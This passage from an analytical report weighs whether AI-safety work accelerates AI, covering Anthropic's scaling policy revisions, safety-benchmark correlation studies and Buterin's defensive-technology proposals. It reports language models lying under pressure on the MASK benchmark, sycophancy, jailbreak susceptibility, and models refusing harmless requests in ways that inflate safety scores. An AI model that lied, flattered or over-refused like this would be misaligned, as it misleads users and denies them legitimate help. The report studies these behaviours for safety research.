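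The argument that people worried about AI sped it up is much stronger for GPT-3 than for Claude. Amodei's team was well ahead of everyone else when it built GPT-3, and it published its methods and overruled colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. Anthropic waited to release the first Claude until another company had shown the public what a chatbot could do. It could still have added to the race, because each new competitor gives the others a reason to spend more.

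### Was earlier better?

One defender of these companies grants that releasing GPT-3 sped up the field without directly benefiting safety, but thinks it was good anyway. The defender argues that because chips keep getting cheaper, developers could have scaled up large models much faster if they had discovered their value several years later, and researchers would have had less time to study each generation. The defender also argues that without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, none of the leading companies would have cared about catastrophic risk. Christiano also thinks in hindsight that this potential for sudden scaling, known as an overhang, was real. He guesses that reducing it did more good than all the extra research that safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

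If the whole boom had started three years later, cheaper chips would have cancelled roughly seven months of the delay. This estimate assumes that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, so the same money would have bought 2^(3/2.5), or 2.3, times as much computing. It also assumes that developers increase the computing in their largest models fourfold each year. At that rate, a 2.3-fold increase takes about seven months. The other two years and five months of delay would have remained unless investors had also raised their spending faster than they really did. They might well have done so, since a later discovery would have had more obvious commercial uses. But the boom itself drove much of the recent investment in chips, so a later boom would have started with less advanced chips than this estimate assumes.

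Whether that trade is good depends partly on what kind of safety research can succeed. People who expect progress to come from experiments on real models want as much time as possible with systems just short of dangerous, and care less about when that period starts. Those who think alignment needs a theory that doesn't depend on today's models simply want more years. The critics think neither approach can work, so they believe no amount of study justifies building the systems.

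### Anthropic's promise to pause

The influence premise is easier to test than the inevitability premise because Anthropic wrote down how it hoped to influence others. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter protections if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. Anthropic called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 the next stage, while Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

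PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. The word "implicitly" became important later, but many outsiders read the policy as a promise. Williams and Freund also call it a commitment to pause in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

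Anthropic (2026) has since said it wanted the policy to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that staff would treat them as urgent. It also wanted to start a "race to the top", in which companies competed to have better safeguards. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic meant to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. It hoped that governments would be helping by the time the protections became too hard for one company to provide.

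### What other companies copied

OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one about five months after that. Some companies also built filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, as Anthropic had. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now call for the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic counts all this as success, and much of it probably is.

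Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, though. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, developed the idea with Karnofsky and promoted it to several companies. The British government also asked leading developers to publish such policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind might have written similar policies even if Anthropic had never existed.

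The protections are better evidence, at least inside the company. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous biological or chemical content. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to such misuse without something like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He isn't sure the work deserved all the effort it received. He is also not a neutral source, since he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, led its rewriting, and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

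Anthropic took the details of its policy seriously enough to report, in a review of its first year under it, lapses such as finishing one set of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). But it also changed some requirements shortly before they would have applied. It had promised to define ASL-4 before it built models that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before activating ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the threats in question didn't depend on such theft. Each change had a plausible reason, but together they suggest that Anthropic loosened the policy when its requirements were about to become burdensome.

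### How version 3.0 changed the promise

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It replaced the old requirements with a public roadmap of safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and with reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts will review some of these reports.

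Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table shows when the promise holds. The last row is inferred from the others because Anthropic lists no commitment for that case.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
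| Every close competitor can show strong safety | To match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weak safety | Nothing specific | No promise |

Leading cautiously was supposed to help most in the last of these situations. The careful company exists because careless rivals are close behind, but under the new policy the presence of those rivals releases it from its promise to wait. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it could still choose to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

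Anthropic's main reason for the decision is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others go on, Anthropic argues, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over a $200 million contract at the time, but Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites an unnamed source who said the timing was unrelated to the dispute.

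A second reason is that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, stronger models are already available. So Anthropic never had clear evidence it could use to call on everybody to act.

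Some of the higher requirements were also out of reach. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could have met the expected security standards within two years only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar.

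He also says the old policy put staff under enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have required Anthropic to take a damaging pause with, in his opinion, little public benefit. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He expects the company to be more honest about risk when an unwelcome finding no longer stops its work. He may be right, but a finding with no consequences also does less to reduce the risk.

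### Was it a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. METR's original 2023 proposal contained an escape clause for cases where careless rivals kept going, and Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy. He accepts that the company is responsible for giving a different impression.

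Some commenters under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong thought that this understated what the company's staff had said. One said he had complained to Anthropic employees about a vaguer promise not to push forward the state of the art, and that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy, unlike that promise, was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Another said that people had relied on the policy when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also pointed out that his 2023 writing had described these commitments as a path to regulation.

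Another commenter objected to Anthropic treating politics as outside its control. If competition forces the company to give up precautions that matter for human survival, he argued, it should tell the public as loudly as it can and ask for a worldwide pause. A defender answered that the new reports and outside reviews are meant to encourage regulation. Both could be right, since publishing a risk report is a much less forceful appeal for help than the commenter wanted. That September, Amodei publicly argued for slowing the pace of AI.

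The policy also took up effort elsewhere in the safety community. One commenter guessed that about 60 per cent of the community's people and money had gone into plans to test models for dangerous abilities and promises about what to do if a model failed. Others thought this too high. If those plans mostly produced published frameworks, the researchers might have achieved more by arguing for direct limits on computing. Karnofsky disagrees, because he has seen even less political support for such limits than for conditional ones.

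Anthropic therefore did influence others, but mostly on the measures that were least burdensome. Other companies and some governments adopted written frameworks, and a few companies adopted filters. Nobody copied a costly unilateral pause under such a policy, because Anthropic never carried one out and withdrew its general promise to pause before it had to keep it. Before the partial training pauses of summer and autumn 2026, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this.

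In the formula q(p₁ − p₂) − ct, p₁ falls when easy precautions spread, because they make careless developers somewhat safer. The revision mainly affects p₂, the chance that a careful developer causes a catastrophe in a close race. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep that chance low when its rivals don't cooperate.

### Would AI have come later without them?

We can only estimate how long the delay would have been without these companies, but one source of evidence is what other developers were already building. Google and Microsoft were also training large language models, so the critics go too far when they say that no other company was ready to do so on such a scale. In October 2019 Google published T5, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of gigabytes of web text. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion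 a year earlier, so the largest published models had grown about elevenfold in twelve months. At that rate somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around January 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did in May 2020.

The estimate of eight months may be too low. The trend began with OpenAI's own GPT-2, and Microsoft built its large model after investing in OpenAI. Growth might also have stalled when training became too expensive for a research budget. But the number of parameters is a crude measure of capability, and an eight-month lead in 2020 may not have stayed the same in later years.

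Evidence from spending decisions suggests a longer delay. Hao concludes that no other company or investor was willing to spend huge sums on scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could pay. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody in China would have received even $1 billion for such a vague goal. At Microsoft, Bill Gates was reluctant to back OpenAI until its researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. Without that demonstration, Microsoft might not have made the $1 billion investment that helped to pay for GPT-3. Yet Google had trained a model with 540 billion parameters by April 2022, well before ChatGPT, so it had the technology and was slower to turn it into a product. Google's researchers had read the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 by then, though, so this doesn't show what they would have done without OpenAI.

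The critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Christiano and Habryka guessed that the release of ChatGPT alone accelerated AI by weeks. These guesses concern different actions and different dates, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bringing a chatbot forward by three years doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by three years, since a field that started later might partly catch up. At the earlier example's rate of 100 units of safety work a year, a three-year acceleration would lose 300 units and an eight-month one about 67, while the guesses about ChatGPT's release came to 31 at most. Depending on which figure is closest, founding these companies could have been well worth the lost safety work or disastrous for safety.

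Better evidence could narrow the range. Budget requests that Google's executives turned down before 2022 would show how much its researchers wanted to scale and what stopped them. Records of whether investors cited OpenAI's results when they funded its rivals would also help, as would cases in which a developer held something back. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, and two computer science graduates published a copy of similar size after six months. But they had OpenAI's paper to work from, and copying a published design is much easier than deciding to spend millions on an untested one.

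The answer also depends on which companies we imagine had never existed. If only Anthropic were missing, OpenAI would still have released ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-3 team to leave and found Anthropic. Without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had less reason to fear that Google would get there first. OpenAI and Anthropic each treated the company before it as proof that AI was coming anyway, though people worried about AI had helped start that earlier company too. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude less than four months later.

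## A study of whether safety benchmarks measure more than capability

Most estimates of how far safety work has sped up AI are guesses about what other people would have done without it. Researchers can measure whether a higher score on a safety test reflects anything besides higher capability, which is a narrower question. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of language models in *Safetywashing*. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, as a company might do by training a larger model and advertising its better score for truthfulness.

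### One capability score from twelve tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and 27 base models, which only continue text, on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. Anyone could download these models, which came from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. GPT-4o, which they scored separately, was clearly ahead of all of them in 2024, and today's models are several generations newer.

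They then reduced the 12 results to one number. First they rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance was 1, which stopped any benchmark from dominating because its scores were more spread out. Each model's 12 results give it a position in a space with 12 dimensions. The models form a long, thin cloud in this space, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. The score is a weighted sum of the rescaled results z:

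capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

The weights w make the models' scores differ as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

This single number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3 per cent in the base models'. Some researchers would use more than one number. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier analysis that found a general ability that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, and another that found several distinct abilities, such as comprehension and reasoning.

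Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that higher numbers meant safer models.

### Four invented models

A small example of this uses two capability tests and two safety tests. One safety test measures truthfulness, and the other measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

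| Model | Reading | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | −1.84 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | −0.76 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 1.21 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 1.40 | 65 | 70 |

When scores on two tests rise together, the first principal component gives the tests equal weights, here 0.71 each. Model 4's rescaled results are 1.34 for reading and 0.63 for maths, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.34 + 0.63), or 1.40.

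If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation for n models without ties is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which for four models is 1 − Σd²/10. The truthfulness order matches the capability order except that models 3 and 4 change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 80 per cent. For jailbreaks Σd² is 10 and the correlation is zero.

A company that replaces model 2 with model 3 can announce that its truthfulness score has risen from 45 to 70, even if all it did was train a bigger model. But the score for resistance to jailbreaks has fallen from 90 to 40, and nothing in the table suggests that an even bigger model would fix this.

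### Which safety tests track capability

The table shows selected results for chat models. It compares the two calibration measures with accuracy on a general knowledge exam instead of with the capability score.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 62.1 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82.2 |
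| | MACHIAVELLI (not seeking power in text games) | −46.1 |
| | Sycophancy (not echoing the user's views) | −66.8 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2 |
| Overseeing systems that outdo people | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.7 |
| | QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 88.8 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5 |
| | Root mean square calibration error | 20.1 |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5 |
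| | BBQ (ambiguous questions about social groups) | −37.3 |
| Resistance to attack | ANLI (deliberately tricky sentences) | 81.5 |
| | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP (biological weapons) | −87.5 |
| | WMDP (cyberattacks) | −86.0 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so a safety benchmark near that level is about as close to capability as two capability benchmarks are to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They called any correlation under 40 per cent low. With only 26 models, chance alone fairly often produces correlations of up to about 39 per cent in either direction, so the true correlation may be zero for most of the benchmarks with low figures.

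When a safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability, developers can raise the score by making a model larger, so a higher score isn't evidence of separate progress on safety. A correlation near zero means something other than capability determines which models do well, such as the developer's training choices. A clearly negative correlation means the property being measured gets worse as models become more capable, unless somebody works on it.

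The WMDP results need to be read differently because the benchmark tests for knowledge that would help someone build weapons, and Ren and colleagues reversed its score so that ignorance counts as safety. It is therefore a capability test with the score reversed, and a model that knows nothing gets an excellent mark. WMDP is more useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge while leaving other knowledge intact. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about harmful output, noting that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have helped to design a weapon.

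Whether a property looks separable from capability can also depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, for which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent confidence, while another is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives 90. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and the second model scores better only because it is more accurate. This is why calibration error alone has a much weaker link with accuracy than the Brier score does.

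Training also affects how closely safety scores track capability. On jailbreaks written by people, the correlation between the two was −79.2 per cent among base models and −31.4 per cent among chat models. Base models have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, so the more capable ones presumably just carry them out better. If refusal training explains most of the difference, it weakened the link between being capable and being easy to misuse, which is some of the study's best evidence that safety does not depend on capability alone.

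### The balance rule

Two years earlier, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capability, making systems safer than ordinary progress would have made them. Under a stricter version of this rule, researchers should leave general capability roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who both later worked on the safetywashing study, use "capabilities externalities" for what this report calls capability side effects.

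To check the rule, researchers measure how much a method improves its safety target and how much it changes standard measures of capability, such as accuracy at recognising objects in photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image models are usually better at this, so a method improves the balance between safety and capability only if it makes a model better at anomaly detection than is usual for its accuracy.

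If ordinary models gain b points of safety for each point of capability, the improvement in the balance is

change in safety − b × change in capability.

Suppose b is 0.5. A method that adds 2 points of safety and 4 of capability scores zero, because it only moves the model along the trend. One that adds 5 points of safety and 4 of capability scores 3. One that adds 3 points of safety and no capability also scores 3, and it is the only one of the three that would satisfy the stricter version.

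One objection is that researchers need more capable systems to study some long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't need them, and that safety researchers can hold back and wait for other people to advance capability. They are also sceptical of careful developers who want to race ahead, because they doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead and think the same resources might reduce risk more if they went into safety research.

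The rule doesn't account for commercial effects. Human-feedback training slightly lowered some of GPT-3's test scores, so checking those scores could have missed the training's effect on investment and competition. Hendrycks and Mazeika did warn that training on users' preferences tends to raise general capability, because users prefer smarter models.

### From correlation to acceleration

The high correlations don't prove that safety research speeds AI up. They come from comparing finished models that differ in size, data and training, not from testing a safety method on one of two otherwise identical models. The most likely explanation for most of them is that capability raises the safety score, whereas step 5 of the argument depends on safety research raising capability.

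In the formula S − rt, a high correlation is mainly a reason to think S is small, because larger models would have brought much of the same improvement anyway. It is weak evidence about t, which is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of the work. But the correlation can affect t indirectly. If researchers win funding and praise for raising a score that tracks capability, some will raise it by making models more capable.

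A test can track capability and still measure something important. A model that gives fewer false answers about drug doses is safer for patients, whatever made it improve. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties matter, but argue that safety researchers should leave them to ordinary progress and work on problems that larger models won't solve. That advice assumes these properties will keep improving as models grow. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and that this changed only with still larger models. The trend could reverse again, and the people most worried about alignment expect trouble from systems far more capable than any in the 2024 study.

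A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark helps prevent catastrophe. Scoring models by coin toss would also produce a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is good. A model could avoid every stereotype in CrowS-Pairs and still help someone attack a power grid.

### Results from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend parts of this work, but none of those described here repeats the whole analysis on newer models. The MASK benchmark scores a model's honesty separately from its knowledge of the truth. Researchers first pressure a model to state something false, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes, and count a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. Among ten leading models, the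 share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2.

Across 27 models, the correlation with the computing used in training was 87.3 per cent for accuracy and −59.9 per cent for honesty. The negative correlation may be partly due to how honesty is scored. A model with no consistent belief can't contradict itself, so its answer isn't counted as a lie, and small models probably benefit from this most.

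Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They measured capability with two knowledge exams and found that the correlation between safety and capability scores depended heavily on the scoring method and the choice of models. One benchmark, R-Judge, requires a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Its correlation with one of the exams was 71 per cent when the score covered both safe and unsafe records, but 16 per cent when it covered only safe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on R-Judge's official score.

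Small samples were also misleading. The correlation between two safety scores was −64 per cent among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 2 per cent among 18. The same caution applies to *ELBench* (2026), an education benchmark on which safety and general capability had a correlation of −35 per cent among nine recent models. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was 8 per cent among 21 models and 34 per cent among 41, a difference that chance could explain. Neither figure supports a general rule that more capable models are easier to jailbreak, though the tests differed from those of 2024.

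Safety benchmarks also measure more than one quantity. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained only 47 per cent of the differences between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer can raise some safety scores by making a model refuse indiscriminately. Anyone applying the balance rule would therefore have to check both that the model's exam results haven't changed and that it still answers ordinary questions.

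Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge could behave very differently. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large scored 46.7 and 44.0 per cent on GPQA, but 0.78 and 0.24 on AgentHarm. A higher AgentHarm score means the agent completed less of the harmful tasks it was given. Such gaps suggest that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and the highest score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison.

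## Defensive acceleration: speeding up protective technology

Defensive acceleration means speeding up technology that protects what a dangerous AI might attack, such as people's bodies, their computers and their trust in one another. Other approaches target AI systems themselves, through training methods and benchmarks, or the people who build them, through treaties. Supporters of defensive acceleration reject world government but still want protection from uncontained AI.

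The idea goes back to differential development, a principle Nick Bostrom put forward twenty years before ChatGPT. He recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. The principle doesn't require anyone to stop a technology permanently, so someone who accepts step 4, that AI development will go on uncontained, can still follow it.

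Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, turned the principle into a programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. He named his philosophy d/acc, a play on e/acc in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin shares much of e/acc's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology in general by even ten years would do enormous harm. But he considers AI a new kind of mind that could end humanity. He describes d/acc both as a more selective form of e/acc and as differential development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

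### Why Buterin distrusts central control

Many people who worry about AI want a single international consortium to build the most advanced systems. Buterin thinks this leads to a "minimal AI world government", because a consortium that built superintelligence would have a natural path to ruling everyone else.

Buterin fears such a ruler because AI could remove the limits that restrained earlier ones. Old empires couldn't watch all their subjects, so dissidents could regroup in distant provinces. AI could read surveillance data about everybody, and robot armies would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools would let 500 people, or even five, control a country. In *d/acc* (2025) he adds that central authorities make mistakes on a large scale, and cites the World Health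 Organization's long refusal to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media. In each one, most respondents said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years for everybody than let one company, government or international body have it alone. His respondents are not representative of the public, but the result was the same on every platform he tried.

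He thinks good defences make central control less necessary. Switzerland could leave most power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Similarly, faster vaccines reduce the need for lockdowns, and secure computers reduce the need to spy on possible hackers.

Spreading AI among many competing companies doesn't satisfy Buterin either. The share of Ethereum's network run by its leading program fell from over 70 per cent to under 45, but only because the community worked for years to prevent any one program from running most of the network. A superintelligence that could improve itself might pull so far ahead that nobody could restore the balance.

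Buterin therefore accepts much of the argument that safety work amounts to acceleration. He writes in *My techno-optimism* that somebody will eventually create a superintelligence unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own computers. That is very close to step 2, and because he doesn't want such a government, he also accepts step 4. He rejects step 5 because he thinks people can choose protective work that doesn't bring AI closer.

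His more radical long-term hope is that people will merge with AI, first through brain–computer interfaces and perhaps later by copying their minds into computers, so that they don't become the pets of superintelligent machines. That would take very capable AI, so the argument that d/acc avoids accelerating AI has to rest on its defensive technologies.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defences into physical and digital ones. He splits the physical ones by scale, and the digital ones by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who is attacking.

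On the large physical scale, he values anything that keeps people supplied and connected when central systems fail. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online after Russia's invasion. The small scale covers biological defences, such as lamps that emit far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that disables viruses in the air but barely penetrates skin.

For computer security, where the attacker is usually obvious, Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could check that a visitor is a citizen of some country and has only one account without learning the visitor's name. This would keep out large numbers of fake users without a central register of identities.

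In disputes over information, people disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's example of a defence is Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts on the social network X. It favours notes that users from different political camps agree are helpful, so one camp can't easily take it over by being larger.

These categories overlap. The satellite link that keeps a hospital online can also guide a drone. Buterin grants that there is overlap and that a technology's role can change over time, but he still thinks the principle is useful, just as the concept of freedom is useful even though people argue about borderline cases.

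### Clean air

Air filtration is the best case for separating protection from AI progress. Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by R₀, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if precautions bring that average below 1. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply, the new average is

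R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18.

He puts the combined reduction in transmission at 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop even measles. R₀ for measles is usually estimated at 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to 0.67 to 1, so his claim just about holds near the top of his range. A 10-fold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading among people with no immunity.

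The overall reduction also depends on coverage. If filters cut transmission fourfold wherever people install them, but only half of all infections would have happened in those places, total transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5 per cent of what it was. That is a 1.6-fold reduction instead of a fourfold one.

However large the benefit, achieving it doesn't require better AI. Factories already make fans, filters and lamps, and improving them doesn't help anyone train a model. In the formula S − rt, t is practically zero, so any protection they add is a net gain. They would also satisfy the rule that safety work should not raise capability. They work against natural diseases as well as engineered viruses released by a terrorist, an army or an AI.

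Other biological defences are more closely tied to AI. Buterin imagines an automatic system that detects a new pathogen and immediately works out how to adjust people's immune systems to fight it. Such a system would probably depend on AI models of biology, and similar models could help someone design a pathogen.

### Software flaws

An AI that finds security flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Buterin expects such tools to favour attackers at first and defenders in the end. He argues that once good tools are widely available, developers will run them on every program before release, leaving attackers little to find.

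A simple model shows when this would be true. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best tool finds each one with probability d. If attackers scan the program first, they find 100d flaws on average. If developers scan it first and fix what they find, and attackers then run an equally good scan that misses flaws independently, the attackers find on average

100 × (1 − d) × d.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers find if they scan first | Flaws attackers find if developers scan first |
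|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Until scanning tools can find half of all flaws, improving them leaves even developers who scan first more exposed. After that, each improvement helps those developers, but developers who scan second keep becoming more exposed. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a tool that finds 99 per cent of them still isn't quite good enough.

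The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because two copies of the same tool would tend to miss the same flaws. But it assumes that developers fix everything they find, and many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody maintains. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. His evidence is weak, because it includes a trend in bug rates taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool.

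Releasing a model in stages can let developers scan their code for flaws before attackers do. If a company trains a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws, it could give a small group of trusted defenders the full abilities and offer the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It could then loosen the restrictions as the defenders fix the flaws.

The table suggests that a head start for defenders is very valuable if the model finds nearly every flaw. But the head start ends when attackers steal the model, trick it into helping, or get a comparable one from another developer, and repairs can take longer than the head start lasts.

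Staged release also doesn't separate cyber defence from AI progress, because defenders who want a general-purpose model's help with software depend on the same research that pushes AI forward. And the company would decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central control Buterin wants to avoid. He would rather have good flaw-finding tools available to everyone, but publishing them immediately would remove the defenders' head start.

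### A weekly signature for the world's AI chips

Bostrom's principle also calls for slowing dangerous technology, and Buterin's first essay offered no specific plan for that. Critics in the safety community told him that decades of work on defence would be of little use if superintelligence were only a few years away. In *d/acc*, he says he found this objection the most compelling.

His first answer is legal liability. Anyone who used, offered or developed an AI that did serious damage could have to pay for the damage. The owner of any equipment that an AI took over to cause a catastrophe could also have to pay. A laboratory with a poorly protected DNA synthesiser would then have a strong financial reason to secure it against any AI.

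If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a worldwide "soft pause" that cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. To make this possible, manufacturers would put a secure chip into AI hardware meant for data centres, with laptops and phones exempt. Each week three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would publish digital signatures, and the hardware would stop unless it received all three. Every device would need the same signatures, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's machines running while stopping another's.

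Because all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing. But the bodies couldn't favour a company, read anyone's data or forbid a line of research, so they would be much less intrusive than the coalition in MIRI's draft treaty. They also wouldn't be a full world government, because they couldn't bind a country that made its own chips without the lock.

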